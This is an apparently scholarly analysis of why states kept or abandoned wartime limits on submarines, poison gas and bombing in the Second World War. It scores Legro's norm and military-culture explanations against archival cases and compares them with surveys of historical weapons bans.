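The criteria can also be scored one at a time, assuming that a high or very high rating predicts adherence, a medium rating predicts a mixed result and a low rating predicts violation.

| Predictor | Submarines (of 3) | Gas (of 3) | Bombing (of 2) | Total |
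|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 1 | 1½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Specificity alone | 1½ | 3 | 1 | 5½ |
| Concordance alone | 1 | 1½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Durability alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always adherence | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Best possible for any norm-level predictor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Durability rises from 2 to 3.5 if we use the rating in Legro's text, where he describes the gas ban's record as mixed, instead of the one in his table. These scores are fragile, since a single ambiguous word can change them by 1.5 points out of 8.

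The last row of the table matters for the comparison with culture because a norm-level predictor has to make the same prediction for every state under a rule, and the states did not all choose alike. Britain wanted to keep the submarine rules while Germany and the United States did not, so the best uniform prediction gets two of the three right. Britain and Germany split on bombing, so any uniform prediction gets one of them wrong. A norm-level predictor could get every case right only on gas. It could therefore score at most 6 out of 8, however well the criteria were chosen. Culture can differ between countries, so a predictor based on it could have scored 8.

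The gap between 3.5 and 7 therefore exaggerates how much worse the robustness hypothesis did, because it could not have earned two of the points. Culture still deserves credit for explaining such differences, which robustness cannot do. But to judge whether strong norms restrain states more than weak ones, it is better to score robustness out of the 6 points available to it, and 3.5 out of 6 is still a bad result.

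The bombing column has the same number in every row because the two countries split, so any prediction that treats them alike earns exactly 1 point. A reader who thinks the League's 1938 declaration should have raised the concordance of the bombing rules can change that rating without changing any score. Only the other two rules therefore test the criteria, and states preferred to keep the simple one more often than the old and widely accepted one.

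Specificity does better than the other criteria because it is the only one on which gas outranks submarines. If low, medium, high and very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the submarine rules total 9, gas 7 and bombing 3. Gas would overtake submarines if specificity counted for more than twice as much as each of the other criteria, and the index would then score 5.5, the same as specificity alone. The combined index therefore fails partly because it weights the criteria equally.

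These scores do not establish that clarity restrains states. Specificity scores half a point more than always predicting adherence, and the difference comes from its hedged prediction on submarines. A random ranking of the three rules would put gas first one time in three. Gas also differed from submarines in many ways unrelated to the wording of treaties. It could drift back over the troops who released it, soldiers could protect themselves with masks, and retaliation might fall on the user's own cities. Schelling's argument about "no gas" gives a reason to think that simplicity helped, but the scores would be the same if states held back because generals found gas a nuisance.

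Culture's score is also less secure than it looks. Culture predicted two violations, by German submarines and British bombers, and both occurred. The eight cases included three violations in all. If those three had been distributed at random among the cases, both predictions would still have been right in 6 of the 56 possible arrangements, or about 11 percent of the time. The result is therefore suggestive but far from conclusive. The cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because British and German decisions affected each other.

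### Other ways to code the outcomes

The most debatable outcome in the table is for German bombing. German aircraft attacked Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. One can defend the coding by treating both attacks as support for armies besieging or attacking a defended city, and by considering Germany's aims in its air war with Britain. But a historian could easily record a violation instead. In that case, the score for robustness would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 and the score for culture would fall from 7 to 6. Specificity alone would score 6.5, slightly more than culture.

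The scoring changes more if we count what states did instead of what they preferred. Legro wanted to explain preferences, but actions mattered more to the people being bombed. By the end of the war, all three states in the submarine cases had attacked merchant ships without warning, and both states in the bombing cases had bombed cities. None of the three states in the gas cases had used gas against the enemies in question. The robustness index still scores 3.5, because its gains on bombing offset its losses on submarines. Culture falls to 5 because its correct prediction that Britain would not be the first to break the submarine rules no longer counts. Specificity scores 6.5, and the ceiling for norm-level predictors rises to 8, because every state under a given rule ended up doing the same thing.

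States under the same rule ended up alike, which is roughly what one would expect if reciprocity governs conduct once a war is under way. Either side can end mutual restraint alone, and the other side's preference then has little effect. So culture may be a better guide to who breaks a limit first than to whether the limit survives, which may depend on something about the weapon or the rule. This is only a conjecture, since it rests on three rules.

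The combined index gets no more than about half the points under any of these changes. Adding the American bombing of Japan as a ninth case, coded as a violation, would give it 4.5 out of 9.

### Criticism of the cultural explanation

The best-known published criticism concerns the cultural side of the comparison. *Culture Clash* (Desch 1998) reviewed the new work on culture in security studies, including Legro's. Desch, a realist, concluded that cultural theories could at best supplement realist ones, which explain what states do mainly by power and material interests. Two of his complaints bear on the eight cases. Cultural variables can be hard to define and measure, and culturalists had often chosen cases in which their theory and realism predict the same thing, so success in those cases did not favor either theory.

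The complaint about overlapping predictions applies well to the gas cases, because armies that disliked gas had a cultural reason not to use it and armies that feared retaliation had a strategic one. Three of culture's seven points come from these cases, and a realist could claim all three. Realists can also plausibly explain the other five cases. Germany had a weaker surface fleet than Britain and more to gain from submarines, while Britain, which depended on imports, had the most to lose from them. After the fall of France, Britain had few ways to attack Germany except from the air. The American submarine campaign, which the cultural explanation fails to predict, is the easiest case to explain by strategic advantage.

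But a strategic advantage is much easier to identify after the war than before it. A fair comparison would predict from prewar information what each state stood to gain, then score those predictions by the same rule. German submarines are a harder case for the strategic explanation than they seem, because Germany started the war with fewer than sixty of them, many too small for the Atlantic. A government might reasonably have decided that such a small force was not worth the risk of angering neutral countries, especially the United States.

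*Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), a set of replies to Desch, defended the cultural research. John Duffield accepted that some of it relied on cases that could not distinguish between the theories, but argued that such cases still help to show that a cultural explanation is plausible, which has to come before more demanding tests. He also accused Desch of a double standard for asking culturalists, but not realists, to succeed in the cases that were hardest for them. Duffield pointed out that realists have the same problem measuring power, which a leading realist defines by an unranked list of factors from population to political stability.

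Legro had tried to choose hard cases. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (1996), he described decisions about the use of force in war as least likely cases for his theory, since most scholars expected bureaucracies' beliefs to matter little when a country's survival was at stake. He and Desch can both be right. Success in such cases counts in the theory's favor, but only where culture and strategic interest predict different choices, and in several of the eight cases they do not.

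A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for *Cooperation under Fire* raised a different problem, that the book leaves open where military preferences come from and whose preferences decide state policy. The German navy may have come to see submarines as weapons against trade because it could not match the British fleet. If so, its culture passed on the effect of an older strategic situation. Duffield answered a similar point from Desch by arguing that a culture's origin matters less than whether it goes on to have an influence of its own, which should show most clearly when circumstances change and the culture stays the same. The war provides some cases of this kind. In the summer of 1940, for instance, Britain faced invasion with an army that had never wanted to use gas, and the records of what its commanders then proposed are better evidence of culture's influence than the scores in a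 table.

### Combining norms and culture

Legro did not want to replace norms with culture altogether, and suggested that a model combining the two might explain more than either alone. For example, international rules may determine which forms of warfare governments argue about. In 1939 governments worried about gas, submarines and bombers, and hardly at all about high-explosive shells, which had killed far more soldiers than gas in the previous war. A rule may also slowly shape a service's culture in peacetime, if officers see no future in a weapon that their government has promised not to use. Or a norm may matter only where a service has no strong view of its own.

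The eight cases give little support for any particular version. Robustness and culture made opposite predictions about German submarines and German bombing, and culture was right both times. Both wrongly predicted American restraint with submarines. In no case would the robustness of the norm have corrected a wrong prediction based on culture, so a sensible way of combining them could not have scored more than 7. Testing whether norms add anything would require cases in which a service had no settled view about a weapon and the strength of the norm varied. These scores also could not show a slow influence of norms on culture, because Legro measured the cultures just before the war, when any such influence would already have shaped them.

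## Archives: what wartime records show about why states held back or did not

A prediction can be right for the wrong reason, so the scores don't show why each government chose as it did. Wartime files are better evidence of motive, because officers and ministers who wanted to keep or drop a limit usually had to persuade somebody else, and many of their orders, minutes and memoranda survive. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) uses British and German files to study what happened around accidents, such as a torpedo that hit the wrong ship or bombs that fell on the wrong city. Governments had not planned these incidents, so their responses are a good sign of whether they were looking for a reason to escalate.

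### German submarines

The German submarine captains who went to sea in August 1939 carried written orders to obey the submarine rules. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine force, repeated the order by radio on 3 September. The restraint was Hitler's policy. He hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States, and submarine attacks on merchant ships had helped bring the Americans into the First World War.

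That evening a captain named Lemp sank the *Athenia* 250 miles northwest of Ireland, and 112 people died. Lemp claimed to have mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the liner was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and Lemp came close enough on a clear evening to see that it had no guns. Legro blames the training that captains received from Dönitz, who had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade and taught them above all not to miss an opportunity. They had so little practice in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones that the navy had to explain the procedure to them just before the war. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, were sure that no German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz thought it quite possible that one was.

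One sinking is weak evidence for a theory of culture. Seventeen other German submarines were in position around the British Isles, and none sank a liner that night, though probably few met one. The decisions of the following weeks are stronger evidence because they involved the whole naval command.

Hitler responded to the *Athenia* by forbidding attacks on passenger ships, even in convoy. The navy then asked for exceptions one at a time. In late September Hitler agreed that submarines could sink ships that used their radios when ordered to stop. In early October the navy let submarines attack darkened ships off the British and French coasts without warning. On 17 October, when the rules had lasted about six weeks, it extended this permission to all enemy merchant ships except passenger liners.

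British conduct gave the German navy some of its arguments. Britain believed the sinking of the *Athenia* was deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which, in Legro's view, violated the spirit of the rules. It armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, on 1 October, advised them to ram. German officers could then argue that British merchant ships were resisting and had therefore lost their protection under the rules. Franck expected unclear rules to produce this kind of permissive interpretation.

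But the navy's internal papers suggest that it would have pressed for the change anyway, and they show that its officers knew where the legal limits were. On 22 September a member of the naval staff proposed that the leadership give its "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels operated. The captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. In mid-October the naval staff wrote that measures promising decisive success should go ahead even if existing international law did not cover them.

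The strategic case for breaking the rules so early was weak. Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines and could normally keep about a third of them on station, while Dönitz thought the campaign needed 300. Legro found that no one expected a significant advantage from unrestricted attacks at the start of the war. Having so few submarines did give the navy a reason not to risk them on the surface against armed merchant ships, but it doesn't explain why Hitler, who had little regard for international law, resisted unrestricted attacks longer than the admirals did. The cultural explanation does, so this is one of Legro's best cases.

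### British submarines

After Germany abandoned the rules, Britain could have justified abandoning them too, as a reprisal, but its submarines followed them until April 1940. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away and could have torpedoed it while submerged. Instead it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. According to Legro, the *Bremen* was carrying troops and was therefore a lawful target. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had no special instructions about the ship and felt bound by international law, which the navy had stressed to submarine commanders at the start of the war.

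The captain's report is good evidence that the rule influenced one officer, and that the navy had made an effort to teach it. Legro argues that the navy was willing to do so because its leaders thought of the submarine as a weapon of weaker powers. They wanted submarines for scouting and for occasional attacks on warships. Legro also points to Britain's first submarine accident, on 10 September, when the *Triton* sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*. Each navy's mistake matched its training, since British crews had trained to attack submarines and German crews to attack merchant ships. But with one accident on each side, the match could easily be a coincidence.

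Britain also gave up little by holding back, because its surface fleet had cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas at the beginning of the war, leaving little for submarines to sink. The Cabinet changed the policy on 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded Norway, when German ships were carrying troops and supplies through waters that British surface ships could not easily reach. The timing suggests that military need was a major reason for the change.

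Legro's partial answer is that the Royal Navy did not seriously consider a submarine blockade of Japan, its main expected opponent until the late 1930s. Japan was an island country that such a blockade could have hurt badly, and Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific. If strategic advantage had determined the navy's thinking, it should have considered a submarine blockade.

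### The American reversal

The American navy shared much of this attachment to battleships and also faced an island enemy, yet it made the opposite decision. American naval leaders "reluctantly" changed their policy less than five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, making civilian-operated trawlers, freighters and tankers targets (Texas A&M University Press, 2009). The speed is suspicious because navies do not usually reverse a long-held legal position within hours.

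Joel Ira Holwitt, an American submarine officer, investigated the decision in *"Execute Against Japan"*, a book that takes its title from the order. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the book argues that the attack on Pearl Harbor was only one reason for the policy, which the navy had been moving toward for at least a year. HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan* describes how Admiral Stark, the head of the navy, and his chief war planner, Admiral Turner, quietly prepared the change. In December 1940 a war plan called Rainbow 3 authorized the commanders of the Pacific and Asiatic fleets to declare "strategical areas" closed to merchant ships, but they were to capture intruders rather than sink them. In February 1941 Admiral Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, asked for clarification, and Stark answered that Hart could assume that Japan's military controlled the country's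 merchant ships.

In his answer, Stark gave a reason why Japanese ships might not qualify for the rule protecting merchant ships, but he did not reject the rule itself. The submarine rules affected what officials wrote but did not stop the policy. Holwitt regards the eventual order as illegal.

Legro's cultural explanation predicted that the United States would keep the rules, and Holwitt's research could be used to defend it. According to Doughty (2016), in *'Execute Against Japan' in 'Pitiless Maritime War'*, the navy debated the question internally in the months before the attack, and both the Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for unrestricted warfare. The navy's culture may therefore have changed by 1941, and Legro may have measured an older one. But if one dates a change of culture by when officers start recommending a new policy, culture can never fail to predict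 the policy.

Strategic advantage seems the better explanation here. Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* traces War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for fighting Japan, through many drafts from 1906 onward, as planners came to expect a war of attrition at sea. Because Japan imported its oil, attrition meant sinking tankers. By 1941 the planners had also seen two years of results from the German campaign in the Atlantic. The navy replaced many cautious submarine captains in 1942, so its older culture may have affected how well it carried out the policy, but that culture did not delay the decision.

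After the war, Admiral Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, helped Dönitz's defense at the Nuremberg trials. Starrett recounts in *Whatever Sinks Your Boat* that Nimitz told the tribunal the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on these breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940.

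### Bombing in 1940

At the start of the war Britain and Germany agreed to avoid bombing undefended cities and civilians, and they kept to this over each other's territory for about nine months. On the night of 11 May 1940 British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. They attacked it again three nights later, along with Aachen, and on 15 May the Cabinet formally approved a bombing offensive against Germany. A historian Legro cites has speculated that Bomber Command ordered the first raids on its own authority. The evidence is inconclusive, but ministers showed little irritation when they heard about the second attack.

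Germany did not retaliate against Britain, although it had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the British air force had acted on its own. The German air force kept supporting the army, and its only strategic bombing during the western campaign was on four days in June, when it attacked French aircraft factories and fuel dumps.

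On 24 August twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and hit the capital by mistake, killing four people. Hitler had the crews sent to the infantry, whereas Lemp had received only a mild rebuke. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. On 7 September Germany began its mass attacks on London.

Germany treated a raid that may have been deliberate as an accident, while Britain responded to a small and probably accidental raid as if it were deliberate. Churchill had asked in July about bombing Berlin and had given 1 September as a planning date, when the nights would be longer and new bombers available. This suggests that the raid on London gave him an occasion for a policy he already favored.

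Legro also mentions that Britain may have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden raids on London. This claim rests on an uncorroborated interview by David Irving, whom an English judge later found to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. It therefore deserves no weight, and the argument does not depend on it.

Legro argues that Churchill came to favor bombing because he adopted the air force's beliefs. In September 1939 Churchill doubted that air power would change the essentials of war, and on 7 May 1940 he opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany had more aircraft. He became prime minister three days later and began to hear regularly from air force leaders, whose service had taught since the 1920s that the effect of bombing on morale far outweighed the physical damage. By 8 July he saw no way to win without an "exterminating attack by very heavy bombers".

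France had also fallen in the meantime, which is a simpler reason for a change of mind. Legro replies that Britain could have used its bombers in other ways, for instance against the invasion fleet or submarines, and that it was best prepared to bomb Germany because the air force had spent twenty years preparing for that. He seems right that culture had shaped Britain's options, but the defeat of France made bombing Germany urgent.

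Another strategic explanation is that Churchill wanted to draw German aircraft away from British airfields and toward London. The Germans did later shift their attacks to London, but there is little direct evidence that Churchill intended this, and the British fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later.

Germany also had strategic reasons for restraint, since Hitler hoped for peace with Britain before turning east. Legro objects that after this hope faded in July, the German air force still received orders to defeat the British air force first and then help with an invasion. But those orders would make sense for anyone planning an invasion, whatever their air force believed. The same air force bombed London for 57 nights in a row that autumn, so its culture had at most delayed the campaign.

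### Incidents with gas

Several incidents could have started a gas war. During the German invasion of Poland, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and did not respond in kind. According to Legro, that assumption was based more on hope than on shrewd analysis.

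British officials tried to avoid acknowledging enemy use of gas. When reports reached London in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use it in Ethiopia, the commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation. The War Office refused because it feared that a threat it might not carry out would show Germany that Britain was afraid of gas. British officials were not to publicize any Italian use of gas. By 1942 there was little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the army preferred to ignore this because India was vulnerable to Japanese attacks. In 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

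The worst incident came in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the harbor at Bari in Italy and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies kept the bombs there in case Germany used gas first. About a thousand civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated water and air. The Allies censored medical reports and tried to keep the gas secret. In case the secret got out, they prepared a statement repeating that they would use gas only in retaliation.

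In these cases each side had a pretext and declined to use it. The records do not establish why, and historians have offered several explanations.

### Fear, usefulness and preparation

Fear of retaliation is the most familiar explanation, and it appears often in the documents. The British army worried about gas attacks on India. In early 1942 Stalin feared that Germany was about to use gas and asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised to retaliate against Germany with gas if it used gas against the Soviet Union. The chiefs of staff were alarmed, because they had no way to check a Soviet report of a German attack and might have to start a gas war on Stalin's word. Germany also had reason to fear retaliation. It had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too, and by then Allied bombers could reach almost any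 German city.

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, raise two objections to explaining this restraint by deterrence. First, the United States used flamethrowers but not gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where they think gas would have been enormously effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind. Second, they ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which they repeatedly risked. Deterrence explains why a government avoids provoking an attack it especially fears, but not why it fears that kind of attack more than others.

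States may have held back from gas because it had little military value. *Collections* (2020), on the military history blog ACOUP, argues that modern armies do without chemical weapons, as they do without zeppelin bombers, because neither works within modern tactical systems. If so, we can learn little about the norm from the long record of restraint.

But decisions in the 1940s have to be explained by what people believed then. A British review in 1939 concluded that armies would use chemical troops more in the next war than in the last. After trials that December, officials called a high-altitude gas spray a potential weapon of great value. General Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, thought that a surprise gas attack would give the attacker a considerable advantage. Price and Tannenwald note that experts never agreed that gas was useless. A weaker version of ACOUP's argument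 might still be right, namely that gas was useful only in a few situations and these seldom came up.

Unpreparedness probably did much to restrain states early in the war, but it explains their later restraint less well. In 1940 Britain had little gas and few means of delivering it, and the German army had built its plans around speed. By 1944 the main belligerents had large stocks and kept them close to the front, as the cargo of the *John Harvey* shows.

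### Army culture and its limits

Legro attributes the restraint to armies that disliked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who had interfered in the First World War and the special privileges of the gas companies, and many looked down on technical soldiers. Artillery officers were in charge of gas development and, Legro writes, "seemed more concerned with their horses". The German army valued quick movement and encirclement, and gas slowed troops down. It required heavy equipment, clogged supply lines and called for central control in an army that left much to its junior commanders.

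Britain's conduct in the summer of 1940 is a hard test of this explanation. In June, with invasion expected, General Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used it first. One of his generals objected that Britain would make a small tactical gain but lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges. Dill withdrew the paper, but Churchill took up the idea. The air force prepared aircraft to spray mustard gas on the beaches, though the invasion never came.

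Dill, the army's professional head, suggested using gas in June 1940, which he would have been unlikely to do if a deep dislike of it had governed the army's preferences. Culture may explain why Britain had so little gas to use that year, but by June the danger outweighed the dislike. A soldier's objection to Dill's plan is also among the clearest evidence of the norm in British files.

In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany. He had no patience with moral objections and compared changing attitudes to gas and to bombing cities with changes in the length of women's skirts. The chiefs advised against it, warning that Germany would retaliate. According to Legro, the air force also did not want to carry gas in place of explosives and incendiaries, which it considered proven. Churchill gave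 way, complaining of having to fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The case fits Legro's argument very well, because the civilian leader wanted to escalate and the armed services, which had their own ideas about how to win, opposed it.

The Soviet case is the hardest to interpret. As the German army approached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, the Soviet government destroyed its own factories and crops to keep them from the enemy, but did not use gas, although the Red Army had chemical troops. Legro again explains the restraint by military culture. But Stalin's appeal to Churchill suggests that fear of German gas was at least as important, and an army retreating in such disorder might not have managed a gas attack anyway.

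### Price's argument about stigma

Price and Tannenwald accept that fear and unpreparedness mattered, but argue that the norm helped to produce both. In 1899 diplomats at The Hague banned gas shells, which nobody had yet invented, largely because the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and officers in the gas services of Britain and the United States exaggerated the dangers of gas to win tariffs and save their departments. Their campaign frightened the public and so strengthened demands for a ban.

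At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and limiting only its use against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use instead. Delegates accepted the ban because they thought it merely repeated earlier prohibitions, and because it did not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol in 1925.

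Schelling's conspicuous line of "no gas" was partly an accident. If Hughes had listened to the experts, the rule on gas would have looked much like the proposed rules on bombing, which left room for argument about which targets counted as military. The belligerents might then have used gas on each other as they used bombs, though there is no way to test this.

Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma against gas kept armies from adopting it as a standard weapon, which left them unprepared in 1939. They argue that the stigma also made gas a symbolic threshold, so governments dreaded crossing it more than other kinds of escalation. In The American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, Price lists more causes, including lucky timing, power politics and moral campaigning.

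Italy used gas freely in Ethiopia, and the argument that norms restrain states can account for this. Europeans associated the ban on gas with "civilized" warfare, and Italy claimed that the Ethiopians did not deserve to be treated as a civilized nation. But fear of retaliation explains the same pattern, since Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with.

Legro replies that the unpreparedness for gas warfare came from the armed services themselves. Governments had also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but the German navy still trained for the first and the British air force still built bombers for the second. Stigma alone therefore cannot explain why preparations for gas lagged, and Legro thinks the services' culture contributed. The reasons he found for the British army's neglect of gas concern chemists, regimental snobbery and money, not treaties.

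Price and Tannenwald could answer that the stigma on gas was different in kind because the ban was absolute. They could also say that officers' distaste for gas is what we would expect in a society that had learned to find it disgusting. This is hard to refute from the files, because officers would dislike gas and spend little on it under either explanation. The comparison with submarines and bombers favors Legro's view that a stigma was not enough by itself, but it doesn't show that the stigma contributed nothing.

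### Schelling's lines and deliberate crossings

Legro makes a different reply to Schelling, which is that enemies usually understood the lines well enough and crossed them on purpose. If clear lines matter because they help enemies coordinate, restraint should have failed where the enemies misunderstood each other. The records from 1939 and 1940 largely support Legro. The German naval staff knew what the submarine rules required when it discussed how to disguise violations. Stark and Turner spent a year preparing to abandon rules that their country had championed. Churchill was planning to bomb Berlin before any bombs fell on London.

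In the theory section's repeated game, the probability e that one side mistakes lawful conduct for a violation depends only on the rule. The incidents suggest that it also depends on what the side judging the conduct wants. Hitler excused the raids on Mönchengladbach, while Churchill did not excuse the raid on London. The gas incident at Jasło is harder to fit to the game, because the rule was clear and the Germans there knew that someone had gassed them. By the game's logic, the violation should have ended restraint, but the German command chose to regard it as an accident.

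This does not refute Schelling's argument, which was about enemies who both want a limit, as they did in the gas cases. A simple limit may make it easier for a government to overlook a violation when it wants to, because it can treat one incident as an exception and still know exactly what limit it is returning to. After the raids of August 1940, there was no such obvious limit to return to.

### What Legro credits to norms

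*Which Norms Matter?* describes five effects that the prohibitions did have, and the wartime decisions provide examples of each.

Norms set certain weapons apart as ones that states might refrain from using. British and German leaders exchanged promises about gas and bombing when war broke out. Legro notes that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves, while some considered it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. The suffering involved does not easily explain that distinction.

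Treaties also limited preparations for war. The peace treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany to own submarines, and by Legro's account treaties and internal politics held back the submarine service for much of the interwar period. This was one reason Dönitz went to war with 26 ocean-going boats instead of 300. Limiting preparations may be the treaties' most valuable effect, but it came from limits on possessing weapons, which are easier to check in peacetime than promises about their use.

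Expected reactions of third parties mattered most in the German submarine decisions. Hitler imposed restraint mainly out of concern for how the United States would react, and the German staff officer who proposed "silent approval" did so because the political situation ruled out open permission. The wide acceptance of the rules had some effect here, but it prolonged restraint by only a few weeks.

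A government that keeps a norm can use an enemy's breach to win sympathy, as Britain did with the *Athenia*. Dill's critic thought this advantage was worth more than using gas on the beaches. The same effect can undermine restraint, because a government that wants to escalate may welcome an enemy violation, as Churchill apparently did in August 1940.

Finally, keeping or breaking a known limit signals a government's intentions. Submarines that stop and search merchant ships suggest that their government still wants a limited war. The signal is only as reliable as the government's control over its forces. On the first evening of the war, Lemp's torpedo attack signalled a different intention from Hitler's policy.

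A norm does not have to be especially robust to have these effects. Even the weak understanding about bombing let each side signal restraint for nine months.

### What the files leave out

Archives record the reasons people gave, and people choose their reasons to suit the reader. An officer arguing with a prime minister who scoffs at morality will talk about bomb loads and retaliation, whatever the officer privately feels about gas. Legro's evidence for culture and the standard evidence for deterrence both depend on these records, so both may understate moral objections. Officials can also overstate moral objections when they expect neutral governments or later generations to read what they write.

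Sometimes the record is false. Lemp's war diary has no entry for the sinking of the *Athenia*, because Dönitz ordered its removal. If the naval staff's proposal of 22 September had become policy, as one of Dönitz's biographers believes it did, other diaries would contain invented warships. (Dönitz denied at Nuremberg that the navy had ever issued such an order.)

The most serious problem is that a strong enough norm leaves no record, because nobody proposes breaking it and so nobody writes down a reason not to. The records are equally blank when everyone considers a weapon useless. Gas was not unthinkable in this sense, since Dill and Churchill both put the idea in writing. But other officers may have had the same thought and kept it to themselves, and there is no way to count them. Evidence of such thoughts occasionally survives. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led Britain's fighter force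 in the Battle of Britain, drafted an article recommending mustard gas attacks on Germany. The chiefs of staff would not approve the passage, so he had to delete it, and historians know about it because he mentioned it in a letter to a friend.

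## Surveys of weapons bans: which prohibitions lasted

The Second World War offers only three prohibitions to compare, and gas differed from submarines and bombers in too many ways for anyone to say which difference mattered. Several scholars have looked for patterns in a longer history, from the medieval ban on crossbows to the ban on cluster bombs. Their surveys are less detailed than archival research, but they cover many more weapons and ways of wording a rule.

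The longest list comes from Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who looked for precedents for limiting military AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They build on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts names six factors that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely it is deployed, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the military or social order, and its notoriety. Effective, disruptive and widely deployed weapons are harder to regulate, while notorious weapons and those that cause wounds doctors cannot easily treat are easier. The record on new weapons is mixed. None of the six factors concerns the wording of the rule.

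Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, compared nine kinds of weapon and warfare and found eight traits that seem to make a ban more likely to succeed, meaning that states adopt it and it limits the weapon's use. Four concern the weapon: it causes needless suffering, it cannot be aimed only at soldiers, it is not very effective, or another weapon can do the same job. The other four concern the ban and its support: the ban is clear and narrow, an earlier rule prepared the way for it, the public cares, and enough of the important states commit themselves. Crootof doesn't say how much each trait matters relative to the others, but gives little weight to the claim of needless suffering because campaigners have made it about nearly every weapon they wanted to ban.

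Scharre and Lamberth reduce all this to whether states want the limit (desirability) and whether it can work (feasibility). Desirability depends on the weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether forces can keep to it in practice, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many states have to cooperate.

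| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity** | – | Clear, narrow ban | Clarity |
| **Durability** | – | Earlier regulation | Success of earlier, similar rules |
| **Concordance** | – | State commitment | Number of states needed, and which |
| Military value | Effectiveness, disruptiveness | Ineffectiveness, other means available | Military value |
| Horror | Untreatable wounds, notoriety | Needless suffering, indiscriminate effects, public concern | Perceived horribleness |
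| Spread of the weapon | Novelty, deployment | – | – |
| Ability to comply | – | – | Ability to comply |
| Verification | – | Partly, under clarity | Verification |

The first three rows are Legro's criteria, and his measure of norm robustness omits the rest. Military value belongs elsewhere in his comparison, under the strategic advantage explanation. The omission of ability to comply is more interesting. Legro rated the submarine rules as the strongest of the interwar norms, but they required a small, fragile vessel to surface beside ships that might be armed and to find a safe place for everyone on board those ships. Scharre and Lamberth think that such practical difficulties are why restraint collapsed. They can't be the whole explanation, since British submarines managed to follow the rules until April 1940, but they would have been a reason to doubt the rules before the war began.

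The two accounts also match only loosely on concordance. Legro looks for wide acceptance, while Scharre and Lamberth think a limit is easier to keep when few states need to accept it. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States kept a two-party treaty on missile defenses for thirty years. Forty-eight states accepted the submarine rules, but the outcome depended on about four of them.

### How the surveys judge success

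Scharre and Lamberth judge a measure's success by how much it restrains states in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. Their summary table lists 44 measures, of which they judge 26 at least generally successful. Six failed, six were short-lived or later collapsed, three had mixed results, and for three ancient prohibitions nobody knows whether armies obeyed them.

These ratings are the judgments of two people, and some are generous. The table rates the 1972 ban on biological weapons as generally successful with some exceptions. One exception was the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions get identical ratings, although the text describes the cluster munitions ban as less successful and lists Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia among the weapons' recent users.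 The rating of the 1925 gas protocol covers only the Second World War.

Other experts would grade some cases differently. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1899 ban on expanding bullets a success on the battlefield, but Lena Trabucco, a military scholar at the University of Copenhagen, uses the regulation of the same bullets to show that the law is fragile when enforcement is weak.

The choice of cases also matters. Two rows concern rulers who restricted guns among their own subjects, Henry VIII of England and the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan. The Japanese government moved the country's gunsmiths to one city, put them on salary and ordered very few guns for 250 years. But it faced no armed rival, so its restraint is hardly evidence about norms between states. Several other rows overlap. Gas and other chemical weapons appear in four and submarines in two, so the table contains fewer independent tests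 than rows.

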